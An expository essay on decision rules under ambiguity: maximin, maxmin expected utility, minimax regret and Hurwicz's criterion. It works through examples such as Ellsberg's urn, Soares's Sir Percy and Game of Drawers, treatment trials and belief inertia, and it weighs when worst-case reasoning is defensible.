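# Guarding against the worst case: why an agent cannot do it for every uncertainty, and how it might tell ambiguity from ordinary risk

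## Risk, ambiguity and the rule of the best worst case

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. On the standard account, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible result of an act by how good that result would be, adds up the products for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. A more cautious agent can ignore the probabilities and choose the act whose worst possible result is least bad. If that agent is free to keep its money, it turns down every bet it could lose, however good the odds. Most theorists who favor guarding against the worst case therefore do so only for some uncertainties and let the agent gamble on the rest, so they have to explain which uncertainties call for caution and why.

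The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, traces the division to 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently insisted on separating risk from uncertainty. Knight kept the word "risk" for what people can measure, and the unmeasurable remainder is now called Knightian uncertainty. The economist Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, preferred the word "ambiguity" and used it for a slightly less strict condition, in which a person has very little confidence in choosing any one reasonable assignment of probabilities over the others. Both terms now usually mean uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. Ordinary risk is uncertainty that the agent weighs by probability and is willing to gamble on. Each agent draws the line between ambiguity and risk for itself, so two agents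 with the same evidence may draw it differently.

### The two rules

A state *s* is one complete way things outside the agent's control might be, for instance that a coin landed heads. An act *a* is something the agent can choose, such as taking a bet on heads. The act and the state together determine an outcome, and the utility *u(a, s)* is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. Examples in this literature usually assume that every extra dollar adds the same utility, so that nobody turns down a bet merely because a second million is worth less to them than the first.

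A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If the agent has a credence *p(s)* in every state, the expected utility of an act is the sum of *p(s)* × *u(a, s)* over all the states, and a bet is favourable when that sum is above zero, the value of declining. Under ambiguity the agent has no single *p*. It has a set of priors *C*, the collection of probability distributions that it takes into account. Each rule gives every act a value and picks the act with the highest:

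Maximin value of *a* = min over states *s* of *u(a, s)*

MMEU value of *a* = min over *p* in *C* of Σₛ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*

Maximin is the older rule. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, calling it "minimax" because they counted losses. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald applied it to choices with no opponent. Sunstein grants that maximin is tempting when probabilities are missing, but says it has serious problems, for example when avoiding the worst case means giving up large benefits.

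MMEU stands for "maximize minimum expected utility", a name from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. An agent following this rule calculates an option's expected utility under each distribution in *C*, then judges the option by the lowest result. The agent is therefore cautious about which distribution to rely on, but still uses the probabilities within each one.

How cautious the second rule is depends on what *C* contains. If *C* holds a single distribution, the agent maximizes expected utility. If *C* holds every possible distribution over a finite list of states, then for any act, one of them puts probability 1 on the state in which that act does worst. The lowest expected utility then equals the lowest utility, so MMEU is equivalent to maximin. Every agent of the mixed kind falls between these extremes, and the choice of *C* determines where it draws the line between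 ambiguity and ordinary risk.

### Sir Percy's coin toss

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once argued about the MMEU rule with a friend who followed it, and wrote about the friend as "Sir Percy". Percy's example is a coin that has already landed and may have been biased in either direction. From the evidence, Percy can say only that his credence in heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. He can buy a bet for 50 cents that pays $1.10 if the coin came up heads, and a bet on tails on the same terms.

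If the probability of heads is *p*, the heads bet is worth 110*p* − 50 cents on average. At *p* = 0.6 that is a gain of 16 cents, and at *p* = 0.4 a loss of 6. Percy goes by the lower figure and declines. The tails bet is worth 110(1 − *p*) − 50 cents, which is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it is also −6 cents, so he declines that too. But he would accept the two bets together, because the pair costs a dollar and pays $1.10 however the coin landed, a sure gain of 10 cents.

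No agent with a single credence in heads would choose this way. The heads bet is favourable for any credence above 5/11 (about 0.455), and the tails bet for any credence below 6/11 (about 0.545). Every credence from 0 to 1 falls in at least one of these ranges, so such an agent always wants at least one of the bets. An agent with a credence of one half wants both, and expects to gain 5 cents from each.

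An agent can sensibly refuse two things separately and still pay for both together. Soares gives the example of two potions that each make the drinker ill when taken alone but together confer superpowers. Percy's behavior is odd because he seems to care only about money, and two sums of money are worth no more together than separately.

A maximin agent makes the same choices as Percy here, for a cruder reason. It sees a possible loss of 50 cents in each single bet and none in the pair. The two agents choose differently when both know the coin is fair. Percy then has only one distribution in his set, so he values the heads bet at 5 cents and buys it, while the maximin agent still refuses it because of the possible 50-cent loss.

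The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the best reason to think Percy's pattern of choice is coherent. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, they derived the MMEU rule from conditions on preference. Most of these conditions are standard, such as that the agent can rank all acts transitively. One of the two that matter most, uncertainty aversion, requires that an agent indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Percy is indifferent between the heads bet and the tails bet. If he tossed a second, fair coin to choose between them, his expected gain would be 5 cents at every value of *p*, because any bias that lowers the expected gain from one bet raises the other's by the same amount. He prefers this mixture to either bet, as someone who values hedging should.

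The other condition, certainty-independence, weakens a standard axiom. The standard axiom requires an agent that prefers *f* to *g* to keep that preference when it mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act gives the same result in every state. Such a constant act cannot offset anything, so the weaker condition still lets an agent change its preference when mixing provides a hedge. They prove that an agent meets all the conditions exactly when it chooses as if by the MMEU rule, for some utility function and some closed, convex set *C*, where convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in *C* is also in *C*. This result supports the rule's coherence, but it does not determine which distributions a person with given evidence ought to put in the set, and two people with quite different sets can both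 satisfy every condition.

### The urn with three colours

Ellsberg's urn problem suggests that many people lean the same way as Percy. The urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The chooser first picks between a bet on "red" and a bet on "black", and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". A winning bet pays $100.

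| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Around 1960, Ellsberg put the hypothetical choices to colleagues and seminar audiences, and gave them time to reflect and change their minds. The most common answer was red over black in the first pair and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow in the second. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. Someone who just wants the $100 would prefer red to black only if they thought red was more probable. They would prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow only if they thought black was more probable than red, because yellow counts equally on both sides.

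The answer also breaks an axiom of Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility dominated the field at the time. Savage held that if two bets pay the same in some event, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. In each of Ellsberg's pairs, both bets pay the same on yellow, and the pairs differ only in that shared payment, which is nothing in the first and $100 in the second. Some eminent respondents, including Paul Samuelson, chose as the axiom requires. Savage himself broke it when Ellsberg tested him, and he stood by his choices. A minority made the opposite choices from the majority, preferring black in the first pair and red or yellow in the second, which also breaks the axiom. Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the majority.

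The MMEU rule reproduces the majority's answer, as the last column of the table shows, if *C* contains every possible mix of the 60 black and yellow balls. Maximin does not. Any of the four bets might pay nothing, so a maximin agent has no preference among them. The people in Ellsberg's seminars were evidently willing to gamble on the draw of a ball but not on the contents of the urn, and only a rule that treats the two differently can describe their choices.

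The majority may have been less cautious than the MMEU rule. Ellsberg described people as choosing as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than their best estimates would indicate, not as actually expecting the worst. He modelled this with a weighted average, ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the set), where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the estimate. If the best estimate is an even split of black and yellow and ρ is one half, the bet on black is worth $16.67, compared with $33.33 for red and $0 for black under the MMEU rule. Setting ρ to 0 gives the MMEU rule, but any ρ below 1 yields the majority's pattern. The urn is therefore evidence that people count ambiguity against a bet, but much weaker evidence that they consider only the worst case.

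### Three tennis matches

Gärdenfors and Sahlin motivated the MMEU rule with an example about tennis. A spectator considers a bet on each of three matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match, including that they are so evenly matched that luck will decide it. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but she doesn't know which. If she must name a single probability that a given player wins, one half seems the only sensible figure in all three matches, and an agent that maximizes expected utility is then indifferent among even-money bets on them. Many people, however, would much rather bet on the first match.

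Part of that preference can be explained without a new rule. A bookmaker who offers a bet on the third match may well know which player is better, and anyone who suspects this has an ordinary reason to decline. An agent with single credences also distinguishes between the matches. It expects a close contest in the first and a rout in the third, and its credences are the same only on the question of who wins. The example tests attitudes to ambiguity only if the bookmaker knows as little as the spectator.

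Suppose he is, and suppose the better player in the third match, whoever she is, wins 99 times in 100. A spectator who follows the MMEU rule and stakes a dollar at even money values a bet on the first match at zero, so she would accept any better odds. Her bet on the third match could be on a player with 1 chance in 100, so she values it at −98 cents. The value of her bet on the second match depends on which probabilities she admits. If she admits every probability from 0 to 1, the bet is worth −$1 at worst, and if she admits only those from 0.3 to 0.7, it is worth −40 cents. The description of the match does not determine which range is right.

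### Cautious Caul

Soares named the players in the third match Anabel and Zara and imagined an idealized agent, Cautious Caul, betting on it. Caul believes that ambiguity is a feature of the world. Others would say that they do not know which player is better, but Caul believes that there are two worldparts, each containing a version of Caul. In one, Anabel wins 99 matches in 100 against Zara, and in the other, Zara wins 99 in 100 against Anabel. Within each worldpart, Caul computes expected value like anyone else. Caul then judges each act only by the worldpart where its odds are worst, so a bet on either player is judged by how it goes where the other player is better.

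A bookmaker now offers Caul 2:1 odds on whichever player it chooses, so a winning $1 bet earns $2. To someone who gives each player an even chance, the bet is worth 50 cents. Caul looks at the worldpart where the chosen player is the weaker one, computes 0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −97 cents, and refuses. The calculation is the same for the other player, so Caul refuses that bet too. Caul would accept bets on both players at once, since one would win $2 and the other would lose $1 in either worldpart, but the bookmaker doesn't offer that.

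Then the bookmaker raises the odds to 100:1. In the worst worldpart the bet is now worth −$0.99 + $1.00, a gain of one cent, so Caul takes it. Caul is still extremely cautious, since it would trade the bet for a certain two cents even though the bet is worth $49.50 at even chances. But it is gambling, because in the worst worldpart the chosen player loses 99 times in 100, and Caul bets the dollar only because the rare win pays enough to cover the losses.

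That willingness depends on Caul treating an upset as ordinary risk. If Caul also treated the result of the match as ambiguous, there would be a worldpart in which the chosen player is certain to lose. The bet would be worth −$1 there, so Caul would refuse it at 100:1 or at a million to one. Caul doesn't know which player is better or which will win on the day, and Soares himself raises the question of how Caul decides that only the first counts as ambiguity. He doesn't specify a method.

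## What goes wrong when every uncertainty is treated as ambiguity

Caul could treat all of its uncertainty as ambiguity. It would then not have to separate ambiguity from ordinary risk, so nobody could accuse it of separating them arbitrarily. Gärdenfors and Sahlin recognized this limiting case of their MMEU rule, in which the set of priors contains every probability distribution. The rule then becomes the maximin rule, because for each act, one of those distributions gives probability 1 to the state in which that act turns out worst.

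An agent that finds probability 1 too dogmatic doesn't change its ranking of acts by excluding only the distributions that use it. Suppose it requires every state to have some positive probability, however small. The set still contains distributions that give the worst state a probability of 0.999 or 0.999999, so an act's expected utility can come arbitrarily close to its worst utility. The agent ranks acts by that limit, which is the same as it was before the exclusion.

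### Bets at any odds

Declining a bet is worth zero in every state. A bet that can lose is worth less than zero in at least one state, so a maximin agent that is free to decline such a bet always will. This is why it turns down the tennis bet at 100:1 and at a million to one.

The economist John Harsanyi illustrated the problem in a 1975 critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. Someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job in the city and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so maximin favors the dull job. Harsanyi added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

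Such caution can mean giving up large gains to avoid a small loss. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* introduces the rule's limits with a table of ten scenarios. One option yields 3 in all of them, and another yields 2 in one scenario and between 100 and 900 in each of the rest. Maximin selects the sure 3, which gives up at least 97 in nine scenarios to gain 1 in the tenth. In another of his examples, an official must decide how well to protect a public facility against natural disasters. Full protection costs $12 million. The next level down costs $6 million and prevents all damage in four scenarios out of five, but it allows $7 million of damage in the fifth, for a total of $13 million. An official who guards against the worst case buys full protection, and so spends twice as much in four scenarios to save $1 million in the fifth.

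Sniedovich suggests viewing this extra cost as an insurance premium. People often sensibly buy insurance that loses them money on average, but they usually consider how likely a claim is, and at some price they stop buying. A maximin agent would pay any premium smaller than the loss, even if it had excellent evidence that the loss would almost never happen.

### Disasters that no act rules out

Harsanyi's examples leave out the risk of dying in New York. If death is the worst outcome in either city, and a careless driver could cause it in both, the two jobs have the same worst case. Maximin then gives the person no reason to prefer either job.

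The general condition for such a tie is easily met. Let *L* be the lowest utility that any act could yield. If every act leads to *L* in some state, every act has a maximin value of *L*, and the agent is indifferent among them. Suppose an engineer is comparing two reactor designs, one that melts down only if an asteroid hits it and one that melts down whatever happens. If a meltdown is the worst possible outcome, the designs tie. An agent that may not call any possibility improbable will have trouble finding an act that could not end in disaster.

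Wald's procedure would have excluded the second reactor. Manski and Tetenov (2023) explain in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* that Wald first discarded any option that some alternative matched or beat in every state and strictly beat in at least one. Researchers commonly skip this step because it can be difficult, and Manski and Tetenov point out that a tie may then include options Wald would have discarded. But most hard choices are between options that each do better in some states, and even with this step the agent has no way to choose among those when their worst cases are equal.

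A more ambitious repair breaks ties by looking at the next-worst outcome. The agent lists each act's outcomes across the possible states, from worst to best. It compares the lowest entries, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. Suppose the agent can take a bet that loses $1 or wins $1 million, and an asteroid might kill it whether it bets or not. The asteroid gives both options the same lowest entry, so the agent moves to the next, sees that it could lose $1 by betting and nothing by declining, and declines. The repair lets the agent choose between the options, but it also makes the agent once again refuse every bet it could lose.

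The repair also makes choices depend on how finely the agent describes the world. Suppose act X yields −10 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, while act Y yields 8 if it rains and −10 if it stays dry. The worst payoffs are equal, so the agent compares the next worst, 5 and 8, and chooses Y. Now suppose the agent splits "dry" into two states according to whether a stranger's coin, which has no effect on the payoffs, lands heads or tails. Ranked from worst to best, X's payoffs are now −10, 5, 5 and Y's are −10, −10, 8, so the agent switches to X. An agent with credences would not switch, because the two new states would share the probability of the old one.

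### A trial that cannot change the doctor's mind

Doctors run trials because they expect the results to affect what they prescribe. Suppose a standard treatment succeeds half the time, and a new one has an unknown success rate *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A trial gives the new treatment to *n* patients, and *k* of them recover. The doctor decides in advance that, after *k* recoveries, she will give the new treatment to a fraction *d(k)* of future patients and the standard one to the rest.

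Manski and Tetenov measure such a policy by weighting each treatment's success rate by the share of patients expected to receive it. Here that gives

0.5 × (1 − E[*d(k)*]) + *p* × E[*d(k)*] = 0.5 + (*p* − 0.5) × E[*d(k)*]

where E[*d(k)*] is the average of *d(k)* over the results the trial might produce if the success rate is *p*.

If *d(k)* is zero for every *k*, the doctor never adopts the new treatment, and half of her patients recover whatever *p* is. Now suppose *d(k)* is above zero for even one result, say 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, that result has some chance of occurring, so E[*d(k)*] is above zero. If *p* is also below 0.5, then (*p* − 0.5) is negative and the policy's expected recovery rate is below 0.5. Every policy that uses the new treatment therefore has a worst case below 0.5. A doctor who guards against the worst value of *p* never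 adopts it, even after 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials.

The harm she avoids can be tiny. A policy of adopting the new treatment if more than 500 of 1,000 trial patients recover does worst when *p* is about 0.488. The trial then leads her to adopt the worse treatment roughly one time in five, and the expected success rate is about a quarter of a percentage point lower than with the standard treatment. If *p* is 1, the same policy raises the success rate by 50 percentage points.

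This doctor treats only *p* as ambiguous. Given *p*, she treats each patient's recovery as ordinary risk. If she treated recovery as ambiguous too, as a full maximin agent would, the treatments would tie, because any patient might fail to recover on either one. So an agent that admits every possible success rate can fail to learn from data even if it doesn't treat every uncertainty as ambiguity.

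Manski in 2004 and the economist Jörg Stoye in 2009 both studied treatment choices of this kind, and Stoye used the term "no-data rule" for a policy that stays the same whatever the sample contains. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, finds the same underlying complaint earlier, in Savage's 1951 review of Wald's book on statistical decisions. Savage thought that Wald had failed to distinguish negative income, which is how badly the agent does, from the gap between what the agent gets and the most it could have got in the same state. He called minimax "ultrapessimistic" when applied to negative income, because in some problems no amount of experimentation would lead the agent to act differently than it would in complete ignorance. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, quotes Savage's 1954 verdict that the principle is "utterly untenable for statistics".

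The charge was especially serious for Wald. During the war he had developed a method for deciding when testers had enough data to stop, after a navy captain complained about how many shells the usual tests used up. He also defended minimax rather mildly, calling it a reasonable solution when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

### Belief inertia

The doctor fixed her policy before the trial. An agent that instead revises its beliefs as results come in does no better if it starts with every possible prior.

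Each prior in the set is now a distribution over the possible values of *p*, and the agent updates each one by Bayes's rule. One prior puts probability 1 on *p* being 0.1. A run of 1,000 successes would be extremely unlikely if *p* were 0.1, but not impossible, so even after such a run, the next patient's chance of recovery under this prior is still 0.1. Many people would object that the set shouldn't include a prior that rules out every other value of *p* in advance.

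Removing the closed-minded priors does not help. Statisticians often use a family of priors that work as if the agent had seen *a* successes and *b* failures before the trial. After *k* real successes in *n* trials, such a prior gives the next patient a chance of (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the chance after 1,000 straight successes is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 99,099, it is 1,001/100,100, or exactly 0.01. Both priors respond to evidence, and the second would also predict recovery after enough further successes. But however long the run of successes, the set contains another prior with a *b* large enough to keep the prediction at 0.01. After the trial, the predictions in the set still cover everything between 0 and 1, as they did before it.

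Philosophers who model belief with sets of probabilities call this belief inertia. James Joyce, who defends such models, accepted it in 2010 as the right result for an agent in extreme ignorance. In his view, learning requires some prior opinion about how data should change one's beliefs, and an agent that admits every prior has no such opinion. That seems to describe the agent correctly, but it also means that anyone who expects to learn from a trial is not in that state and would be wrong to reason as if they were. The statistician Peter Walley concluded in 1991 that an agent has to begin with a smaller set of priors, for example by limiting *a* + *b*, and the agent must then decide how small.

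### Minimizing regret

Savage's first remedy was to keep the worst-case reasoning but apply it to the gap he had accused Wald of neglecting, which is now usually called regret:

Regret of *a* in *s* = max over acts *a′* of *u(a′, s)* − *u(a, s)*

The agent chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under this rule, the doctor would find even a trial on a single patient worth running.

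| Policy | Lowest expected success rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the new treatment | 0.5 | 0.5, if *p* = 1 |
| Always adopt it | 0 | 0.5, if *p* = 0 |
| Adopt it if the one patient recovers | 0.4375, if *p* = 0.25 | 0.0625, if *p* = 0.25 or 0.75 |

The maximin doctor goes by the middle column and never adopts. The doctor who minimizes regret goes by the last column and follows the trial, and no other policy based on one patient has a smaller maximum regret. Minimizing regret also removes many of the ties. If an asteroid would kill the agent whatever it did, every act has zero regret in that state, so the asteroid doesn't affect the comparison. The agent also accepts a bet that could lose $1 or win $100, because its maximum regret is $100 if it declines and only $1 if it accepts.

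But the agent would also accept that bet if it knew the chance of winning was one in a billion, because an agent that treats all uncertainty as ambiguity ignores known probabilities. It would buy any lottery ticket whose prize is more than twice the ticket's price. Minimizing regret makes the agent less timid, but it also makes the agent reckless if it never takes probabilities into account.

Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose A yields 6 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, while B yields 3 and 2. The largest regret is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the agent picks A. Now add an option C that yields 0 and 5. The agent doesn't want C, whose largest regret is 6, but C raises the best available result in the second state from 2 to 5. This raises A's largest regret from 2 to 5 and leaves B's at 3, so the agent switches from A to B.

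Giocoli describes Savage's defense against this complaint. Savage thought that an individual always has some credences and so doesn't need minimax. A group whose members disagree might need it, because it picks the compromise that gives the most dissatisfied member the least reason to object. Some members may favor C, so it is fair for the compromise to change when C becomes available. But this defense gives a lone agent facing ambiguity no reason to minimize regret.

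Parmigiani argued that using regret does not escape the original charge of ultrapessimism. He gave an example in which the agent is ultrapessimistic when it minimizes regret but not when it minimizes negative income. He also proved that, for any payoff table with at least three states and two final acts, some experiment would leave a minimax agent ultrapessimistic, whether or not the table is in regret form.

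Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, answered that the two versions of minimax are still not equally bad. In some problems, no experiment has any value to an agent that applies minimax to negative income, but one can always devise an experiment that an agent minimizing regret would pay for. This is compatible with Parmigiani's result, which establishes only that some experiments are worthless to an agent minimizing regret. Sadler adds that Bayesian agents, who have a single prior and maximize expected utility, also decline to pay for some relevant experiments. For example, a test that could move a doctor's credence from 0.90 to either 0.85 or 0.95 is relevant to what she believes, but she has no reason to buy it if she would prescribe the same drug in either case. Sadler's answer seems enough to refute the charge that minimax regret makes all data useless.

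Stoye similarly found that minimizing regret often comes close to picking whichever treatment did better in the sample. But if doctors can sort patients by some characteristic and assume nothing about how the groups resemble one another, the agent learns about each group only from that group's own members. As the number of groups grows, the agent goes back to deciding without data.

The doctor also has to choose her policy before the trial. If she instead waits for the 1,000 successes, updates every prior in the full set, and then considers regret, belief inertia leaves her with values of *p* arbitrarily close to 0, as well as *p* = 1. Adopting the treatment and rejecting it then each carry a possible regret of about 0.5, as they did before the first patient.

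Savage himself gave up on the program. Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices he had once hoped to justify.

### Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another way to soften maximin in 1951. The agent gives each act a score that mixes its best and worst results:

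Hurwicz score of *a* = λ × max over *s* of *u(a, s)* + (1 − λ) × min over *s* of *u(a, s)*

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and maximin sets it to 0. In Sniedovich's table of ten scenarios, putting just 1 percent of the weight on the best case makes the agent give up the sure 3 for the option that yields between 2 and 900. A positive weight also breaks ties among acts that share a worst case, unless they share a best case as well. But an agent that must take remote catastrophes seriously presumably must take remote miracles seriously too, and if every act might lead to either, the ties return.

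Hurwicz also asked, more generally, what could justify looking only at the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* presents a simplified version of his answer, which uses four conditions. First, the agent's preferences are transitive. Second, they respect a weak form of dominance: the agent never ranks an act below one that does no better in any state, and strictly prefers an act that does better in every state. Third, the agent cares only what the results are, not which state yields which result. Fourth, if each of two acts gives the same result in one state as in another, merging those two states does not change how the agent ranks the acts. These conditions imply that the agent is indifferent between any two acts with the same best and the same worst result. Breaking ties by the next-worst outcome violates the merging condition,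 as the example of the stranger's coin showed.

The conclusion is hard to accept, even though each condition sounds harmless for an agent with no probabilities. If one act yields 0, 0, 1 across three states and another yields 0, 1, 1, the agent is indifferent between them, although the second is better in one state and worse in none. Strengthening the dominance condition to require a preference for the second act makes the conditions contradict each other.

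In the doctor's trial, Hurwicz's formula again ignores everything between the best and worst cases. Suppose the trial has 1,000 patients and she scores her policies by the formula with a λ of 0.1. The best case is *p* = 1, in which every patient in the trial recovers, so she wants a policy that adopts the treatment after a perfect record. Adopting it after a less than perfect record cannot improve that best case, and it makes the worst case slightly worse. She therefore adopts the treatment if all 1,000 patients recover but rejects it if only 999 do.

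### Where worst-case reasoning works

Sunstein defends a narrower use of maximin. He begins with three conditions from Rawls, who never recommended the rule for general use: the chooser cannot assign probabilities or has very little confidence in them, cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and could face hardly acceptable outcomes under the other options. When all three hold, maximin is plausible, but Sunstein acknowledges that the advice may then be trivial, since anyone would avoid a catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. In real regulation, however, precautions usually cost a great deal.

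Sunstein suggests that regulators ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with no probabilities for either. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein thinks a regulator who can easily absorb the $10 million might reasonably allow it. This balancing requires a rough idea of how large the gains and losses are, but not how probable they are.

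Sunstein also rejects a common objection from economists, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin. He argues that risk aversion is an attitude to gambles with known or estimated probabilities, and a chooser under pure ambiguity has no such probabilities. He concedes that the objection has force when the chooser knows, for example, that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. His reply defends maximin for an agent that cannot put bounds on the probabilities, but an agent that treats every uncertainty as ambiguity also applies maximin to fair coins and well-studied drugs, where the objection still has force.

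Engineers often design for the worst case. Soares accepts this practice for small, contained systems such as train control, but he holds that maximizing expected utility leads to the same designs there, so the practice need not count in maximin's favor. Suppose a collision would cost a billion dollars and stopping a train for a few minutes costs a thousand. Stopping then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that it prevents a collision is above one in a million, so a designer who maximizes expected utility will also have the train stop at nearly any sign of danger.

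Programmers face a similar choice. One program usually answers in 120 milliseconds but takes 20 seconds about once in 4,000 requests, for an average of 125 milliseconds. Another averages 150 and never takes more than 200. Many programmers would choose the second, because a 20-second delay can break whatever is waiting for the answer and so does far more than 100 times the harm of a 200-millisecond delay. If the program only did some profitable calculation that nothing was waiting for, the first would be better.

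### Leaving out the remote possibilities

The designer of a train control system does not consider the literal worst case. An earthquake could derail the train however well the signals worked, but the designer leaves it out because no signal can prevent it or because it is too unlikely to matter. Most people would tell a maximin agent to ignore the asteroid and the collapsing bridge in the same way. The agent might then cross the street and still guard against serious dangers.

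The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defense of maximin Sunstein discusses, applies the rule to environmental threats such as climate change, but only if the outcomes are in some sense "realistic". Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can assign at least some probabilities, even if only by judging that outcome's probability to be trivially small. Sniedovich makes a similar demand of analysts who test a decision only against states close to their best estimate. If their uncertainty is as severe as they claim, they have to justify leaving out all the other states, as well as where they centered the test and how far it reaches.

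An agent that ignores states below a cutoff, say one in a million, still has to weigh possibilities by probability, as it would for any ordinary risk. Suppose a plane could crash in a thousand different ways, each with a chance of one in two million. An agent that checks them one at a time will ignore crashes altogether, though the total chance of a crash is one in 2,000. To avoid this, it has to add the chances together before it applies the cutoff. If it then ignores the asteroid because the chance is small enough, and guards against the crash because the chance is not, it is already treating some uncertainties differently from others.

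## The case for drawing no line at all

An agent that ignores disasters because they are improbable has begun to weigh possibilities by probability. A Bayesian agent does this for every possibility. It assigns a single credence to each one, even those that others call ambiguous, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Because it draws no line between ambiguity and ordinary risk, it avoids the objection that such a line is arbitrary. Soares defends this position in *Knightian uncertainty*, where he rejects the MMEU rule.

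Soares holds that uncertainty is in the agent's head. Percy's coin has already landed, and the range from 0.4 to 0.6 describes what Percy knows about it. A credence of one half that a fair coin under a cup landed heads also describes what someone knows. Soares sees no reason to treat these two gaps in knowledge as different in kind. He thinks the MMEU rule makes sense only to someone who believes part of their uncertainty is out in the world, either because something hostile controls it or because each alternative really exists.

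That doesn't seem to follow, because Percy could agree that all his uncertainty is in his head and still say that he has better grounds for some credences than for others. But he would then have to explain why weaker grounds call for a different rule, when he could look for more evidence and expect to change his mind.

Soares also holds that every choice is a bet. People learn to distrust bets because whoever offers one often knows something they don't, so "no" is a good default answer. In the coin and tennis examples, the agent can decline and receive exactly zero, so refusing looks safe. A patient deciding about an operation has no such default, because leaving the illness untreated also has uncertain results. If every option is ambiguous, the MMEU rule can still rank them by their lowest expected utilities, but the agent can't avoid gambling.

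### The Game of Drawers

Soares devised the Game of Drawers to show that the MMEU rule doesn't ensure a tolerable outcome when things go badly, though it sounds as if it would. A player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. The player treats the identity of the box as ambiguous and the chances inside the drawers as known.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
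| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average: +$3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average: +$5) | Gain $10 |

Drawer A's lowest expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2, both in Box 1, so the MMEU rule selects drawer A. The player then loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, although drawer B was certain to pay at least $2. Soares expects most people to open B. A maximin agent would also open B, and so would a Bayesian who valued every dollar equally, unless its credence in Box 1 was above 5/6. At even credences, that Bayesian would value A at $4 and B at $6.

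Soares concludes that the rule makes the agent too defensive about one part of its uncertainty and as reckless as any Bayesian about the rest. It is too defensive about the boxes because it considers only Box 1, where A is better by $1, and ignores Box 2, where B is better by $5. Inside the drawer, it accepts a 99 percent chance of a large loss because the average comes out slightly ahead.

The charge of recklessness is the weaker half of the objection. People are surely put off drawer A by the likely loss of $1,000, and an agent that follows the MMEU rule can dislike losses as much as anyone. Suppose it counts gains at face value but treats a loss of $1,000 as a loss of $1,002. The lowest expected value of drawer A then falls to about $1, and the agent opens B. If the payoffs are in units of utility instead, opening A in Box 1 isn't reckless, because a Bayesian who knew it faced Box 1 would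 do the same. The example does show that someone who adopts the MMEU rule out of fear of ruin has to get that protection from their utilities, just as a Bayesian does. The complaint about ignoring Box 2 stands whether the payoffs are in dollars or utility.

### A match that is already over

Caul was willing to bet on either Anabel or Zara to win their tennis match at 100:1. Soares changes the example so that the match has already taken place, and a trusted friend gives a spectator a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. The spectator hasn't worked out whether the sentence is true, but a perfect reasoner would have done so at once. It therefore seems that the spectator's credence that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1.

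Suppose the spectator treats the choice between those two credences as ambiguous and follows the MMEU rule. One prior in the set makes it certain that Anabel lost, and another makes it certain that Zara lost, so a $1 bet on either player is worth −$1 at worst, whatever the odds. The spectator would refuse a bet at a billion to one even if it could choose the player, though it has learned nothing that counts against either. A Bayesian spectator has a credence of one half for each player before and after the match, and accepts any odds better than even.

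This Bayesian can still take account of how unsettled its credence is. Suppose the bookmaker offers 2:1 odds and is willing to wait. A $1 bet made now is worth 50 cents on average, while working out the sentence first guarantees a win of $2, so the work is worth up to $1.50. The Bayesian expects the work to move its credence to 0 or 1, without knowing which, and acts on that expectation. Soares thinks an agent can be humble about its credences in this way without a second decision rule.

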